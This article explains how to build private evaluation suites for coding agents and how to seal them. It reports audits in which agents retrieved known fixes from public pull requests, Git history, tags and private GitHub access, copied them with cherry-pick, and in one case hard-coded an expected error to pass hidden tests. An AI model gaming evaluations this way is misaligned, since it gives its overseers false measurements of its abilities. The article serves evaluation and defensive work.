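# Private evaluation suites for coding agents: keeping answers out of reach and making tests hard to fool

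## How a coding evaluation is built from repository history, and how the answer gets in

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A developer gives it a request in ordinary language, and it changes the code. An organisation that relies on such agents can use work its own developers have already done to find out how often those changes are right. It gives the agent an old version of its software and a request that a developer once handled, then checks the agent's change with tests written for the developer's solution. A collection of such tasks is an evaluation suite. The suite is private if neither the code nor the solutions have ever been public.

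The suite measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives the model its prompt, tools and limits and collects its work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines agent evaluation this way. The harness can change the outcome. In an example from *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026), a model tries to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently replaces every match, so the code is wrong even though the model chose the right edit.

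### From an accepted change to a test task

A code repository stores a project's current files and the history of earlier versions. Each saved step in that history is a commit. To change shared code, a developer usually opens a pull request, a proposed set of commits that colleagues review and then merge into the main version. A merged pull request already contains most of what a test task needs: the code before the change, a solution that people accepted and, often, new tests.

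In an invented example, a company's billing software has a function called `invoice_total` that adds 10% tax to each line of an invoice, rounds that tax to a whole cent, and sums the results. A customer who buys three items at €1.04, each on its own line, owes 10.4 cents of tax on each. The function rounds each tax to 10 cents, so the total is €3.42. Tax on the whole €3.12 is 31.2 cents, so the correct total is €3.43. A developer rewrites the function to add up the lines first and round once, writes a test for the case, and gets the change merged.

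To turn this into a task, the evaluator goes back to the base commit, the version of the code just before the developer's change. The evaluator then adds the request: "Invoices with several lines can be a cent out. Calculate tax on the whole invoice and round once." The request should include what the developer knew at the start, but nothing revealed only by the solution.

The evaluator then separates the merged change into the reference fix, also called the gold patch, which changes the program itself, and the tests, and hides both from the agent. The evaluator runs the tests on the old code and again with the reference fix applied, then classifies each test by its two results. The test with three lines at €1.04 fails on the old code and passes after the fix, so it is a fail-to-pass test. An older test, with a single line at €20.00 and an expected total of €22.00, passes both times. It is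 a pass-to-pass test, which checks that the agent's fix doesn't break existing behaviour.

The agent gets the request and the old code and works in a sandbox, an isolated machine or container. *TensorBench* (2026), a benchmark built on a framework for numerical computing, grades the work in a typical way. The harness extracts the agent's work as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed since the base commit. It then applies the diff to the old code in a second, fresh container, rebuilds the software and runs the tests. Because the container is fresh, nothing else the agent did in its sandbox, such as installing a package, can affect the grade. In the invoice task, the agent succeeds only if both hidden tests pass. An agent's solve rate is the share of tasks on which it succeeds.

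This design goes back to *SWE-bench*, a public benchmark for which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected some 93,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that developers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed test files, which left 11,407 candidates. They then installed each old version, ran the tests before and after the reference fix, and discarded every task that would not run or had no fail-to-pass test, which left 2,294 tasks. Each task records the base commit, the problem statement, the reference fix, the test changes and two lists named `FAIL_TO_PASS` and `PASS_TO_PASS`. The problem statement uses only text written before the pull request's first commit, to keep details of the solution out. Claude 2, the best model originally tested, solved 1.96% of the tasks. It had no tools and worked from files that a search step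 had picked for it. In August 2024 the SWE-bench project released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that engineers had confirmed as solvable, and AI companies came to quote scores on it with each model release.

### When the tests misjudge a change

The test oracle is whatever decides whether a submitted change is correct. In this design, it is the set of hidden tests. These tests can pass a wrong solution (a false accept) or fail a correct one (a false reject).

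Suppose an agent working on the invoice task calculates tax on the whole invoice, as requested, but drops the fraction of a cent instead of rounding to the nearest cent. Its code still passes the hidden test, because 31.2 cents becomes 31 either way. Three items at €1.06 would expose the mistake, since the tax is then 31.8 cents, but no test covers that case.

| Version of the code | Three lines at €1.04 (hidden test expects €3.43) | One line at €20.00 (hidden test expects €22.00) | Three lines at €1.06 (no test; correct total €3.50) |
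|---|---|---|---|
| Base commit | €3.42 | €22.00 | €3.51 |
| Reference fix | €3.43 | €22.00 | €3.50 |
| Agent's change, dropping fractions | €3.43 | €22.00 | €3.49 |

The agent gets full credit for code that undercharges by a cent whenever the leftover fraction is half a cent or more. This example has a single fail-to-pass test, which is common, since only 40% of SWE-bench's tasks have two or more.

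The same example would produce a false reject if the developer had put the rounding into a new helper function, `round_once`, and written the test to call it by name. If an agent rounded correctly inside `invoice_total` instead, the test would stop with an error because `round_once` wouldn't exist, and the harness would record a failure. Running the tests before and after the reference fix wouldn't reveal the problem, because this test also fails before the fix and passes after it.

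Jimenez and colleagues excluded tasks whose tests call functions that the reference fix introduces, but at least one got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, in which the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name doesn't appear in the request, and many valid solutions fail because they don't define it. In another task, from the algebra library sympy, the original pull request fixed three separate problems. The request given to the agent describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three, so an agent can fulfill the request and still fail.

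Developers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, not to judge every possible solution, and the colleagues who review it can ask questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives this as a reason why such tests can be too strict. Its audit estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, are broken. Developers write private pull requests in the same way, so an organisation that mines its own history should expect the same faults. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions can also partly cancel in the overall solve rate, so the rate may look plausible even when individual verdicts, and perhaps the ranking of two agents, are wrong.

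### What an organisation wants to learn from its own suite

A team may use an evaluation to choose between models, check whether a new version of its agent is better than the last, or notice when something has stopped working. Anthropic, which sells models and so has an interest in quick upgrades, writes that teams without evaluations face weeks of testing when a new model appears, while teams that have them can upgrade in days. It also distinguishes capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, from regression evaluations, which should stay near 100% so that any drop signals damage. Tasks can move from the capability suite to the regression suite once agents solve them reliably. A suite in which every candidate already solves nearly everything will therefore catch breakage but help little in choosing a model.

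Public scores are easier to get, but they measure how agents perform on other people's code. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared the reference fixes of 2,487 tasks from five public benchmarks on three measures: how widely the change spreads over files and directories, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how connected, complex and frequently edited the surrounding code is. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of the three, even pairs with the same label, such as "feature implementation". They advise teams to measure their own completed changes in the same way before trusting a public score, though a close match would not by itself predict how well an agent does on the team's work.

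SWE-bench Verified is a narrow sample in other respects too. Brand and Denain (2025) point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that the web framework Django supplies nearly half of its tasks, and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of the tasks in under an hour. A firm whose agents will mostly be changing an old Java payment system learns rather little from a score on those tasks. A public score also doesn't help much with diagnosis. Mullen and Gunderman (2026), in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, describe harness developers who see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points and don't know why. If the tasks come from a team's own history, the team can at least open the failed one and ask the person who wrote the original fix.

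Hidden tests alone don't measure code quality, whether the suite is private or public. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 agent-written changes for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their also rejecting about a third of the human-written originals. Some of the rejected changes did not work or broke other code, and others were poorly written. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to review, so the gap between passing tests and being accepted may differ for current agents.

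### Training contamination and runtime retrieval

Every task built from repository history already has a solution, which can reach the agent before or during the evaluation. The example so far has assumed that the agent works out its own solution.

Training contamination means that the model saw the task or its fix during training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an example from HumanEval, an older public set of short Python exercises. The experimenters gave one exercise to ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and let it continue past its answer. It wrote out the next four exercises in order, each with its reference solution, and reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from the original, though none of this text was in its input. Isolating the sandbox cannot prevent this, because the answer is already in the model.

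In runtime retrieval, the agent finds the existing fix while working on the task instead of deriving one. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes one such run on bluemonday, a software package that removes dangerous code from web pages. The experimenters had deliberately left the project's full history in the sandbox. Before editing anything, the agent searched that history once for an issue number and opened the commit that came up. Its edits then followed that commit almost line for line.

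Going back to the base commit in Git, the usual program for managing repositories, replaces the files in the working folder, but a full copy of the repository also has a hidden folder that can still hold every later commit. In the invoice task, an agent could search that folder for the word "invoice" and read the developer's solution. It might also find the merged pull request on the company's code server, if the sandbox can reach that server, or a newer release of the billing software installed on the same machine. Removing every such route is called sealing. The bluemonday experimenters' standard procedure is to delete the history and start a new one that contains only the buggy version.

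Retrieved and memorised answers call for different checks, because a lookup leaves a command in the trajectory (the full record of an agent's messages, commands and results), while a memorised fix may leave no trace there. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in software that runs across many machines, uses both kinds of check. To detect retrieval, it reviewed the trajectories and found agents looking up later commits, with the help of folder names that revealed the original issue number. To detect memorisation, it gave GPT-5.4 bug reports with no repository, tools, history or internet access, after setting aside the 54 of 120 reports that already contained the exact name of a file or function from the reference fix.

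A private repository is a good defence against training contamination. If the invoice fix never appeared on the public web, training data gathered from the web can't contain it. This protection can lapse. *TensorBench* notes that its own task descriptions, tests, trajectories and successful solutions can all enter later training data. An organisation that publishes its tasks, or gives them to a provider that trains on customer data, has to treat them as exposed from then on. It can replace them with tasks built from newer changes, as Jimenez and colleagues also proposed for public tasks.

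Making the repository private blocks only the public routes by which an agent can retrieve the answer during a run. Those routes matter a great deal for open-source tasks. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain's audit for the coding-tool company Cursor, found that 63% of one model's successful runs on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix, mostly from the web. Jain prefers non-public repositories partly because agents can then keep the web access they would have in real work. But the organisation still holds the answer in its own history and on its own code server, and agents have found it there. Rajendhran reports this in *Preventing agents from cheating on our custom SWE-Bench*, about a benchmark that the company Superconductor built from its own pull requests. The agent needs a copy of the repository to do the task, so whoever prepares that copy has to remove the later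 commits and block access to the server that holds the rest.

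## Cursor's audit of SWE-Bench Pro: how agents found published fixes, and how the routes were closed

To measure how often agents retrieve fixes, Jain had an auditing agent read 731 trajectories from SWE-bench Pro, the same as the number of public tasks in the benchmark. The coding agent in these runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. Jain's employer, Cursor, sells its own model, Composer 2.5, and has a private benchmark. Cursor therefore has an interest in showing that public scores mislead, although Composer fares worse in the study than its rivals.

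Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, built SWE-bench Pro from pairs of consecutive commits where the later commit fixes a bug or adds a feature. For the public tasks, both commits are on the web. The best models solved around 23% of those tasks when the benchmark was new. Opus 4.8 solved 87.1% in Jain's ordinary runs.

### What the auditor found

For each run, the auditor received the request and the full trajectory, and decided whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. It did not receive the test results. An auditor that had them might be more likely to flag a shortcut when the agent had solved a hard task, and withholding them prevents this bias.

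In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected source file on the public web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it searched the repository's own history for the later commit that fixed the bug and copied the change. Jain doesn't say how far these groups overlap, so together they cover between 57% and 66% of the runs. The 63% mentioned earlier is the share among successful runs only.

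Agents needed very little effort to retrieve a published fix. In a run on Apache Druid, a database, Opus requested the list of files changed by the merged pull request from GitHub's programming interface, which returns the changes themselves in the same reply. In another run, Composer printed the commit that fixed the bug it was assigned, then ran `git cherry-pick`, which copies an existing commit onto the current version. A few agents also found the hidden tests. One found a web page that displayed a task's hidden tests and reference fix. Another obtained the hidden test files and wrote the error message they expected into its code, which passes the tests whether or not the program works.

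Jain gives no error rate for the auditor, and some verdicts must have required judgement. Rerunning the benchmark with the answers out of reach gives a second measurement that doesn't depend on the auditor.

### What sealing did to the scores

For the second measurement, Jain removed the repository's history and cut off the web except for package registries, the public stores from which programs download libraries. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5 from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Jain tested more models on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages. These are some of the 18 results:

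| Model and effort setting | Open (%) | Sealed (%) | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, max | 91.16 | 82.03 | 9.1 |
| Opus 4.7, max | 84.80 | 80.47 | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15 | 71.60 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 79.00 | 75.20 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 77.80 | 74.40 | 3.4 |
| Opus 4.6, max | 76.33 | 76.06 | 0.3 |

Sealing lowers some models' scores much more than others, so it changes the comparisons a team would use to pick a model. Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the open runs but by only 6.0 in the sealed ones. Composer falls from ninth of the 18 configurations to last. Jain therefore does not treat Composer's open SWE-bench Pro score as reliable.

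Jain concludes that newer, more capable models retrieve answers far more often than older ones, except for OpenAI's GPT models, whose losses stayed between 1.1 and 3.8 points on SWE-bench Multilingual. The size of the gap also depends on the prompt, because agents tried to retrieve answers more often when Jain told them to keep working without stopping. The study doesn't report how much scores vary between repeated runs, so a gap of a point or two could be chance.

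*DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026), a talk about a benchmark from the training-data company Datacurve, reports that Opus 4.6 tried to recover fixes from Git history in 25% of the runs examined and Opus 4.7 in 18%. Gemini models did so in about 1%, and GPT models never did. The older Opus model tried more often, which complicates the trend, because in Jain's runs it gained almost nothing from open access. The prompts and harnesses differed, and Shi counted attempts whether or not they succeeded, so Opus 4.6 may have searched often but found, or used, little.

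### How much of the score depended on retrieval

It is tempting to read the 63% as the undeserved share of Opus 4.8's score, but the sealed result rules that out. Of 731 tasks, 87.1% is about 637 solved. If the agent retrieved 63% of those, it retrieved about 401 fixes and derived 236. In the sealed harness it solved 73.0%, or about 534 tasks, which is 103 fewer. Suppose the agent again solved all 236 tasks it had derived, and none of the 94 it had failed. Then 298 of the sealed successes came from the 401 tasks with retrieved fixes:

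(534 − 236) / 401 = 298 / 401 ≈ 74%

Retrieval was involved in 54.9 points of Opus's score, but only 14.1 of those points depended on it, so Opus could have solved roughly three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix anyway. The points that depended on retrieval made up about 16% of Opus's open score, compared with 28% of Composer's.

The estimate assumes, among other things, that the agent could have solved the lost tasks only by copying. But sealing may also have removed legitimate help, such as documentation and the source code of other libraries, which developers use every day. If so, the agent could have solved some of the 103 lost tasks without copying if it had normal web access, and the true share is above 74%. Chance could make the true share lower, because an agent may fail a task in one run and solve it in the next. Each task newly solved in the sealed run means that one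 fewer of that run's successes came from the 401. In the extreme case where the agent solved all 94 of its earlier failures, the share would fall to 51%.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor's verdicts are correct and that the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1%. "Solved anyway" includes any fix the model remembered from training.

### Why removing the remote leaves the fix behind

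Many benchmarks used unsafe sandbox setups that looked safe. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, shows the setup script for a Django task from SWE-bench. The script downloads the repository, resets it to the base commit and removes the "remote", the stored address of the server it was copied from. In the earlier invoice task, the developer might have merged the fix in March, the company might have released it in April as version 2.4, and the evaluator might have copied the repository in June.

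1. `git clone` downloads every commit up to June, including the fix. It also downloads the names that point to commits. Some are branches, which move as work continues. Others are tags, which stay put and usually mark releases, such as `v2.4`.
2. `git reset --hard` restores the old files and moves the current branch back to the base commit. Each commit records the one before it but not the one after, so a plain `git log` now lists nothing newer. The later commits are still on the disk.
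3. `git remote remove origin` deletes the server's address and the branch names that Git had copied from it. The tag `v2.4` remains. An agent that runs `git log --all`, which starts from every remaining name, gets a list that includes the fix.

Deleting the tags too would not be enough. Git keeps a local log of where each branch used to point, and a reset leaves a temporary pointer to the previous position. Even a commit that nothing points to stays in storage until Git deletes it, and `git fsck --lost-found` lists it.

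A complete clean-up therefore deletes every other branch and tag, empties the log, removes the temporary pointers, and only then has Git erase everything that is no longer reachable. Superconductor does this in its own benchmark and keeps the history from before the base commit. An evaluator can check the result by using Git to look up the fix commit by its identifier inside the finished sandbox, which should fail.

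### From a warning to repeated leaks

Epoch AI warned in 2025 that a model could reach the fix through tags or leftover commits, but thought current models were unlikely to do so. Later that year Kahn, at Meta, reported that agents were doing it on SWE-bench Verified. In the discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, a reader quoted an agent working on a bug in the testing tool pytest. The agent had found that later versions already contained a fix for the bug, and decided to apply the same fix.

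Members of the SWE-bench team replied there that they had written code to remove future history and had thought it was enough. They had read many trajectories without noticing the problem, and thought that only recent models had begun to exploit it, perhaps because of their training. One member said it affected "a tiny fraction" of runs. A reader pointed out that the team had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old trajectories, so nobody knew how many runs were affected.

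The team removed the later commits from its images, the ready-made copies of each task's sandbox, and cleaned them further in early 2026. These changes didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. Cursor's images were older than the fix, so agents in Jain's study could still search the commit history.

Poolside, a company that trains coding models, found the same fault when its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-bench Pro rose by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put the model first on the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, but it hadn't improved on other benchmarks. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin traced the jump to later commits in the sandboxes. The model was in the middle of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outcomes and so can reinforce any route to a pass, including copying. They found the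 same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and SWE-PolyBench, and leftover tags in SWE-bench Multilingual. SWE-PolyBench's published images were clean, but its code for building new ones would have reintroduced the leak.

DeepSWE, the subject of Shi's talk, had a milder form of this problem. Contributors wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never merged their solutions into the original projects, so no later commit should contain a reference fix. However, the first version left later commits visible, and a project might have made a similar change independently. Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company searched the original projects and had found no such changes as of June 5.

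Version 1.1 deletes the later commits. Datacurve ran ten configurations on both versions, and their scores changed by −3.8 to +9.1 points, with an average rise of just under one point. The revision also changed the grading, repaired dependencies and dropped unreliable tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of deleting the commits. Still, the results are roughly what one would expect if those commits had contained nothing useful. According to Epoch AI, agents had no internet access, so they couldn't have made up for the missing history by searching the web.

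### The two seals and what gets past them

Jain's harness replaces the whole Git history with a single commit containing the starting code, so there is no need to track down every pointer to a later commit. This is the bluemonday experimenters' standard procedure. The harness restores the original history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual. *DevOps-Gym* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Java and Go tasks, also removes the Git data, citing Kahn's report.

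Starting a fresh Git history is easier to get right than pruning the old one, but it only removes answers from Git's folder. A newer release of the same software elsewhere on the machine would still contain the fix. In theory, the agent's code could also read the answer during scoring, because it runs during the tests, when the old history has been restored. Jain reports no such case, and an evaluator can avoid the risk by restoring only the commits that the tests need.

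Jain's harness denies all network access by default, and a proxy (a server that relays requests) lets through only requests to listed package registries. A list of permitted sites works better than a list of forbidden ones, as Poolside's experience shows. When Adams and colleagues blocked GitHub, agents looked for the code in web archives, on the hosting service Bitbucket and in package registries. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) distributes a version of SWE-bench Pro with isolated history and GitHub blocked, which would leave those other routes open unless something else closes them.

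Blocking GitHub also caused problems at Poolside because the programs that set up the agent and grade its work needed the site to install software. Setting access rules separately for each program helps. Harbor, a widely used framework for running such tests, has an offline setting that also stops the agent from contacting its own model. The public package of Datacurve's *DeepSWE* benchmark therefore runs on a variant of Harbor called Pier, which gives each agent its own list of permitted addresses.

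Jain calls the allow-list a "best-effort control", and the registries are its weak point. In one Poolside run, the agent had to repair a function in the astronomy library astropy. It tried to download an older release from a registry to read the same function there. The command failed, but a working command for a later release would have downloaded the corrected code. For open-source libraries, the proxy should therefore block the package under test, or at least any release newer than the base commit. A company's billing software may well be in its internal registry, even though it isn't in a public one.

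Some models can also call a web search tool that runs on the provider's servers. Blocking the sandbox's network doesn't stop these searches, so the evaluator has to turn the tool off in the harness. An agent may also have internet access when its prompt says it doesn't. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic found six evaluation runs in which this happened with Claude. Sending a few test requests from inside the sandbox before the real runs would catch this kind of mistake.

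### Open and sealed runs in GameLogicBench

Retrieval also affects tasks that don't come from bug fixes. *GameLogicBench* (Che, Ge and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to program the rules of games built with Godot, an open-source game engine. In the 23 largest tasks the agent works inside an existing project, and 20 of those projects are public. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a component that controls how a character moves, after all its functions have been emptied. The task description gives the project's name, and the answer is the original file, so pruning later commits wouldn't hide it.

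Che and colleagues ran five combinations of model and harness on these tasks with the network open, and again in a sandbox that could reach only the model. They searched the open-network trajectories for web addresses, search queries and commands, then read what these had returned. Four of the five combinations had retrieved original source code, and agents had reused it directly in the trajectories that the researchers checked by hand. All four solved a larger share of the tasks with the network open.

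This result agrees with Jain's but rests on much less data. With 23 tasks, each task accounts for 4.3 points. When Che and colleagues repeated three sealed configurations on the full set of 72 tasks, the standard deviation between runs was two or three tasks. Luck could therefore explain any one of the four increases, but it is a poor explanation for all four because the trajectories contain copied code. The sealed runs' prompts also included a notice, absent from the other runs, that the agent had no internet access. That notice probably helped the sealed agents a little by saving them futile attempts to connect, so it is unlikely to explain why they did worse.

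### Clues that someone has already fixed the bug

An agent can suspect that a fix exists without remembering it. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a command-line program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the system's installed copy of jq, but that copy worked correctly because the image was built after the project fixed the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and went looking for the solution.

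Neither of Jain's seals removes a clue like this. To remove it, the evaluator would have to install software versions that were current at the date of the base commit, or leave out the program under test. Sealing can also add clues, because a well-known project with only one commit in its history looks odd, as does a notice that the internet is off. Private tasks probably reveal less, because the agent can't recognise a famous project or an old public bug report.

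An agent that suspects it is being tested may change its behavior in ways unrelated to retrieval, such as by taking more care than it would in ordinary work. Jain regards this as an open problem that sealing doesn't address. Even when sealing keeps copied fixes out of a score, the score can still poorly predict how the agent behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

### Whether a sealed task is still realistic

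When some people on Hacker News asked why the benchmark had included Git history at all, several others answered that developers read old commits to find out why code is the way it is, and often search the web. One added that it's also sensible to look on a colleague's branch for an existing fix. The reply was that real developers don't have commits from the future. That is a good reason to remove later commits, but not the earlier ones, which Jain's single-commit repository also deletes. Superconductor's pruning keeps the earlier commits, though the clean-up is more delicate. A team needs pruning if it wants to measure how well agents use a project's history, but a single-commit repository is enough for comparing models on self-contained fixes.

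It is harder to decide which parts of the web an agent should be allowed to use. Adams and colleagues describe a task from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, in which the agent had to reconstruct a program that renders images by tracing rays of light. The agent found smallpt, a small published renderer, on its author's website. Smallpt had inspired the task but was not its solution, and finding solved problems that resemble one's own is a large part of engineering. Some tasks also can't run offline. One requires the agent to download a video and extract the moves of a text adventure from it. On that task, an agent running on GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the list of moves.

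Poolside therefore leaves access open for some benchmarks and relies on instructions and audits. It added a sentence to SWE-bench Pro prompts that forbids using online solutions to the task or copying from other branches, tags or logs. In early tests on a version of its model that was especially prone to retrieving fixes, retrieval became less common but didn't stop. The sentence also lets the evaluator fairly mark a run as a failure if the agent retrieves the fix, because the agent has broken an explicit rule.

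Poolside is also building model-based judges to find such runs. The judges work well on the forms of cheating that Poolside has described to them but will miss others, so people and separate review agents keep reading samples of trajectories. Those reviews uncovered some of the tricks that the judges now check for.

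## Superconductor's benchmark: a company's own codebase that still held the answers

Superconductor sells a workspace where software teams run coding agents from several providers. It also builds benchmarks from customers' merged pull requests, and it runs one on its own product, a Ruby on Rails web application. In July 2026 Rajendhran reported that agents had retrieved the original solution in 49 of 339 attempts at this benchmark, about one in seven. Superconductor gains from publicity for custom benchmarks, but this finding discredited its own leaderboard.

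Superconductor chose ten merged pull requests that it considered good engineering. Its post *See which coding agent is best on your own codebase* explains that an AI model infers a specification from each pull request, and each agent works from it in its own cloud environment. Models from several providers then grade the result for correctness, completeness and code quality. In February 2026 the graders were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, according to Superconductor's *GPT-5.3 Codex vs Opus 4.6*. An agent that copied the original pull request would probably get high marks, because the team picked these changes for their quality.

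### What the audit found

During a routine check, one solution by Composer 2.5 looked suspiciously close to the team's own. The work log showed that the agent had searched the pull requests with `gh`, GitHub's command-line program, downloaded the current main branch, found the commit it was supposed to reproduce and copied it with `git cherry-pick`. Such cases were uncommon until the company tested Grok 4.5 and found evidence of cheating in 20 of 30 attempts.

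The full audit covered 38 combinations of model, harness and settings. Of the 49 agents that retrieved the solution, 32 reused it directly, and 17 read and relied on it without copying it outright. Twelve had used `gh` or GitHub's search. One Grok agent searched GitHub, fetched the branch that contained the solution and opened its files.

GPT-5.6 models accounted for 16 of the 49 cases. Earlier GPT models had retrieved little or nothing in Jain's and Shi's tests, and GPT-5.4 had no such cases in Superconductor's benchmark. A team therefore can't assume that a provider's next model won't retrieve the answers just because the last one didn't.

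Superconductor then pruned the later history from each sandbox, as described above, and blocked web access to GitHub. It repeated the affected runs and found no reference in the logs to the merged commit or anything later. Only two agents tried to fetch more history after finding it cut off. Grok 4.5 at its highest effort setting, running in Cursor's harness, fell from first place to eighth, and Composer 2.5 fell from eighth to sixteenth. With ten tasks, chance can easily move an agent a few places, but the Grok configuration had retrieved the solution in seven attempts, so its original rank was unreliable.

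### Why a closed repository was not enough

Rajendhran doesn't say outright that the repository is private, but it very probably is, since it holds a commercial product's production code. Rajendhran also doesn't say what credentials the agents had. However, `gh` normally needs a login to list pull requests, so at least some agents must have had working access to GitHub. If the repository is private, that access must have included permission to read it.

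The product's ordinary set-up would provide such access. Superconductor's *GitHub* documentation describes an app that customers install on their GitHub account to open their repositories to the workspace. Each project is then linked to the repositories its agents will work in. These narrow permissions are good security practice, but they don't protect a benchmark whose tasks are mined from a repository's history, because the agent is given access to the repository that contains the fix. GitHub likewise limits its Copilot agent's access token to the repository where the agent is running.

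Superconductor's audit shows the limit of Jain's case for letting agents keep their usual tools on private code. When a task is mined from an accepted change, the fix is already in the organisation's history, so there is "no fix to retrieve" only if the agent can't access that history or any tool that draws on it.

Removing the credential from the sandbox may not cut off the agent's access. In some Docker sandboxes, a proxy on the host machine supplies the login, so authenticated commands work even though the sandbox never contains the secret. The evaluator therefore has to revoke the agent's permission as well. Ruby on Rails (2026), in a report on its own agent benchmark, gives a separate reason to keep secrets out of the sandbox, warning teams to assume that any secret there will eventually appear in a trajectory file.

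### Routes to the fix inside an organisation

In the table below, "documented" means someone has reported agents using this route to retrieve a fix from a company's own code. "Reasoned" means the route follows from how the tools work, without such a report.

| Route | How it can reveal the fix | Seal | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository credentials | The agent downloads the current main branch or the merged branch | Withdraw access to the code server, including access through a proxy | Documented |
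| Pull-request tools | The agent searches merged pull requests and opens the change | Remove the tools and block the server behind them | Documented |
| Internal code search | The index covers today's code, including the fix | Index a copy of the code at the base commit | Reasoned |
| Issue trackers and chat | A ticket links to the fix, or a colleague describes it | Supply only text written before work on the fix began | Reasoned |
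| Build logs | Logs from later builds name the fix commit or its tests | Remove logs of builds made after the base commit | Reasoned |
| Later releases of internal packages | The agent installs or reads a version that contains the fix | Offer only versions released before the base commit | Reasoned |
| The agent's own memory or index | Notes or summaries from earlier work describe the fix | Start with an empty memory and index only the sealed copy | Reasoned |

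Answers on the code server can also leak through the copy that the evaluator prepares. When a repository has no remote, Anthropic's Claude Code can upload it to a cloud session as a bundle. If the repository is a full clone, the bundle includes the history of all branches.

Code search is an easily overlooked way for answers to leak. In *CodeScaleBench*, Jarmak (2026) compared an agent that had the source code on disk with one that had to find it through search tools from Sourcegraph, Jarmak's employer. At first the tools searched the latest version of each repository instead of the version the task called for, which Jarmak noticed only after studying the trajectories. Jarmak then made about 180 copies of repositories, each pinned to the right commit. Jarmak treats the mistake as an unfair comparison and doesn't describe any copied fixes, but in a benchmark of past bugs the same mistake would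 put the corrected code in the search results.

The link between a ticket and its patch makes it easier to build a task from an issue tracker, but it also makes the task easy to cheat on. For *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google*, Rondon, Wei and colleagues (2025) selected internal bugs that were each tied to exactly one patch. An agent that could open such a ticket with its links intact could follow them to the answer. A ticket's text can also give away the fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis in which about a third of one agent's apparent successes on SWE-bench involved leaked solutions. It also notes that an issue may contain the intended algorithm or a link to the merged change.

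Products keep adding routes like these. In October 2026, Superconductor announced that its agents could look up a team's tickets, chats and "implementations", its word for agents' attempts at a ticket. If agents had this feature during a benchmark run, one might find another's attempt at the same task, which would be a leak even if the original pull request were inaccessible. According to a comparison by Sourcegraph, which competes with both products, Cursor indexes summaries of merged pull requests and Augment Code indexes commit history. An index built before the evaluator sealed the repository would still contain the fix, even if the sandbox were otherwise clean.

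The nearest evidence for packages is the Poolside agent that tried to download another release of astropy. Endor Labs, a security company, also lists an already-fixed copy in the workspace among the sources of answers in its benchmark. Network settings made for everyday work can allow package downloads. Superconductor's *Network sandboxing* describes a default list of "common package registries" that includes GitHub, and tells customers to add their private registry if agents can't install from it. An evaluator who reuses such a list may give agents access to both the code server and the internal package store.

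### Removing, freezing or filtering a tool

Employees' agents normally have many of these tools, so a sealed score describes an agent with less help than it gets at work. The difference can be large. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) reports that at Meta, an agent with about three times as many tools, including code navigation and knowledge search, solved more tasks than one with a basic set. The loss depends on the tasks. When Sourcegraph evaluated its own search tools on 288 tasks, they helped the agent locate relevant files but left task completion effectively unchanged. Roughly 74% of the tasks were solvable with plain text search. A team whose requests usually name the file to change can probably leave code search out of its benchmark, but a team that traces faults across many services would be testing its agent under unrealistic conditions without it.

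Removing a tool is the simplest option and the easiest to check, but the evaluator also has to remove access to the data behind it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* gives the example of an agent without web search that can still download pages or fetch from the code server from the command line. Removing a tool can also penalise ordinary work. In *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026), the experimenters banned `git log` and `git show`. Where they couldn't disable the commands, they marked a successful run as failed if its trajectory contained either one. The same rule would have failed many honest runs at Superconductor, where all 339 agents ran Git commands, most commonly `git log`, and 290 of them did not retrieve the solution.

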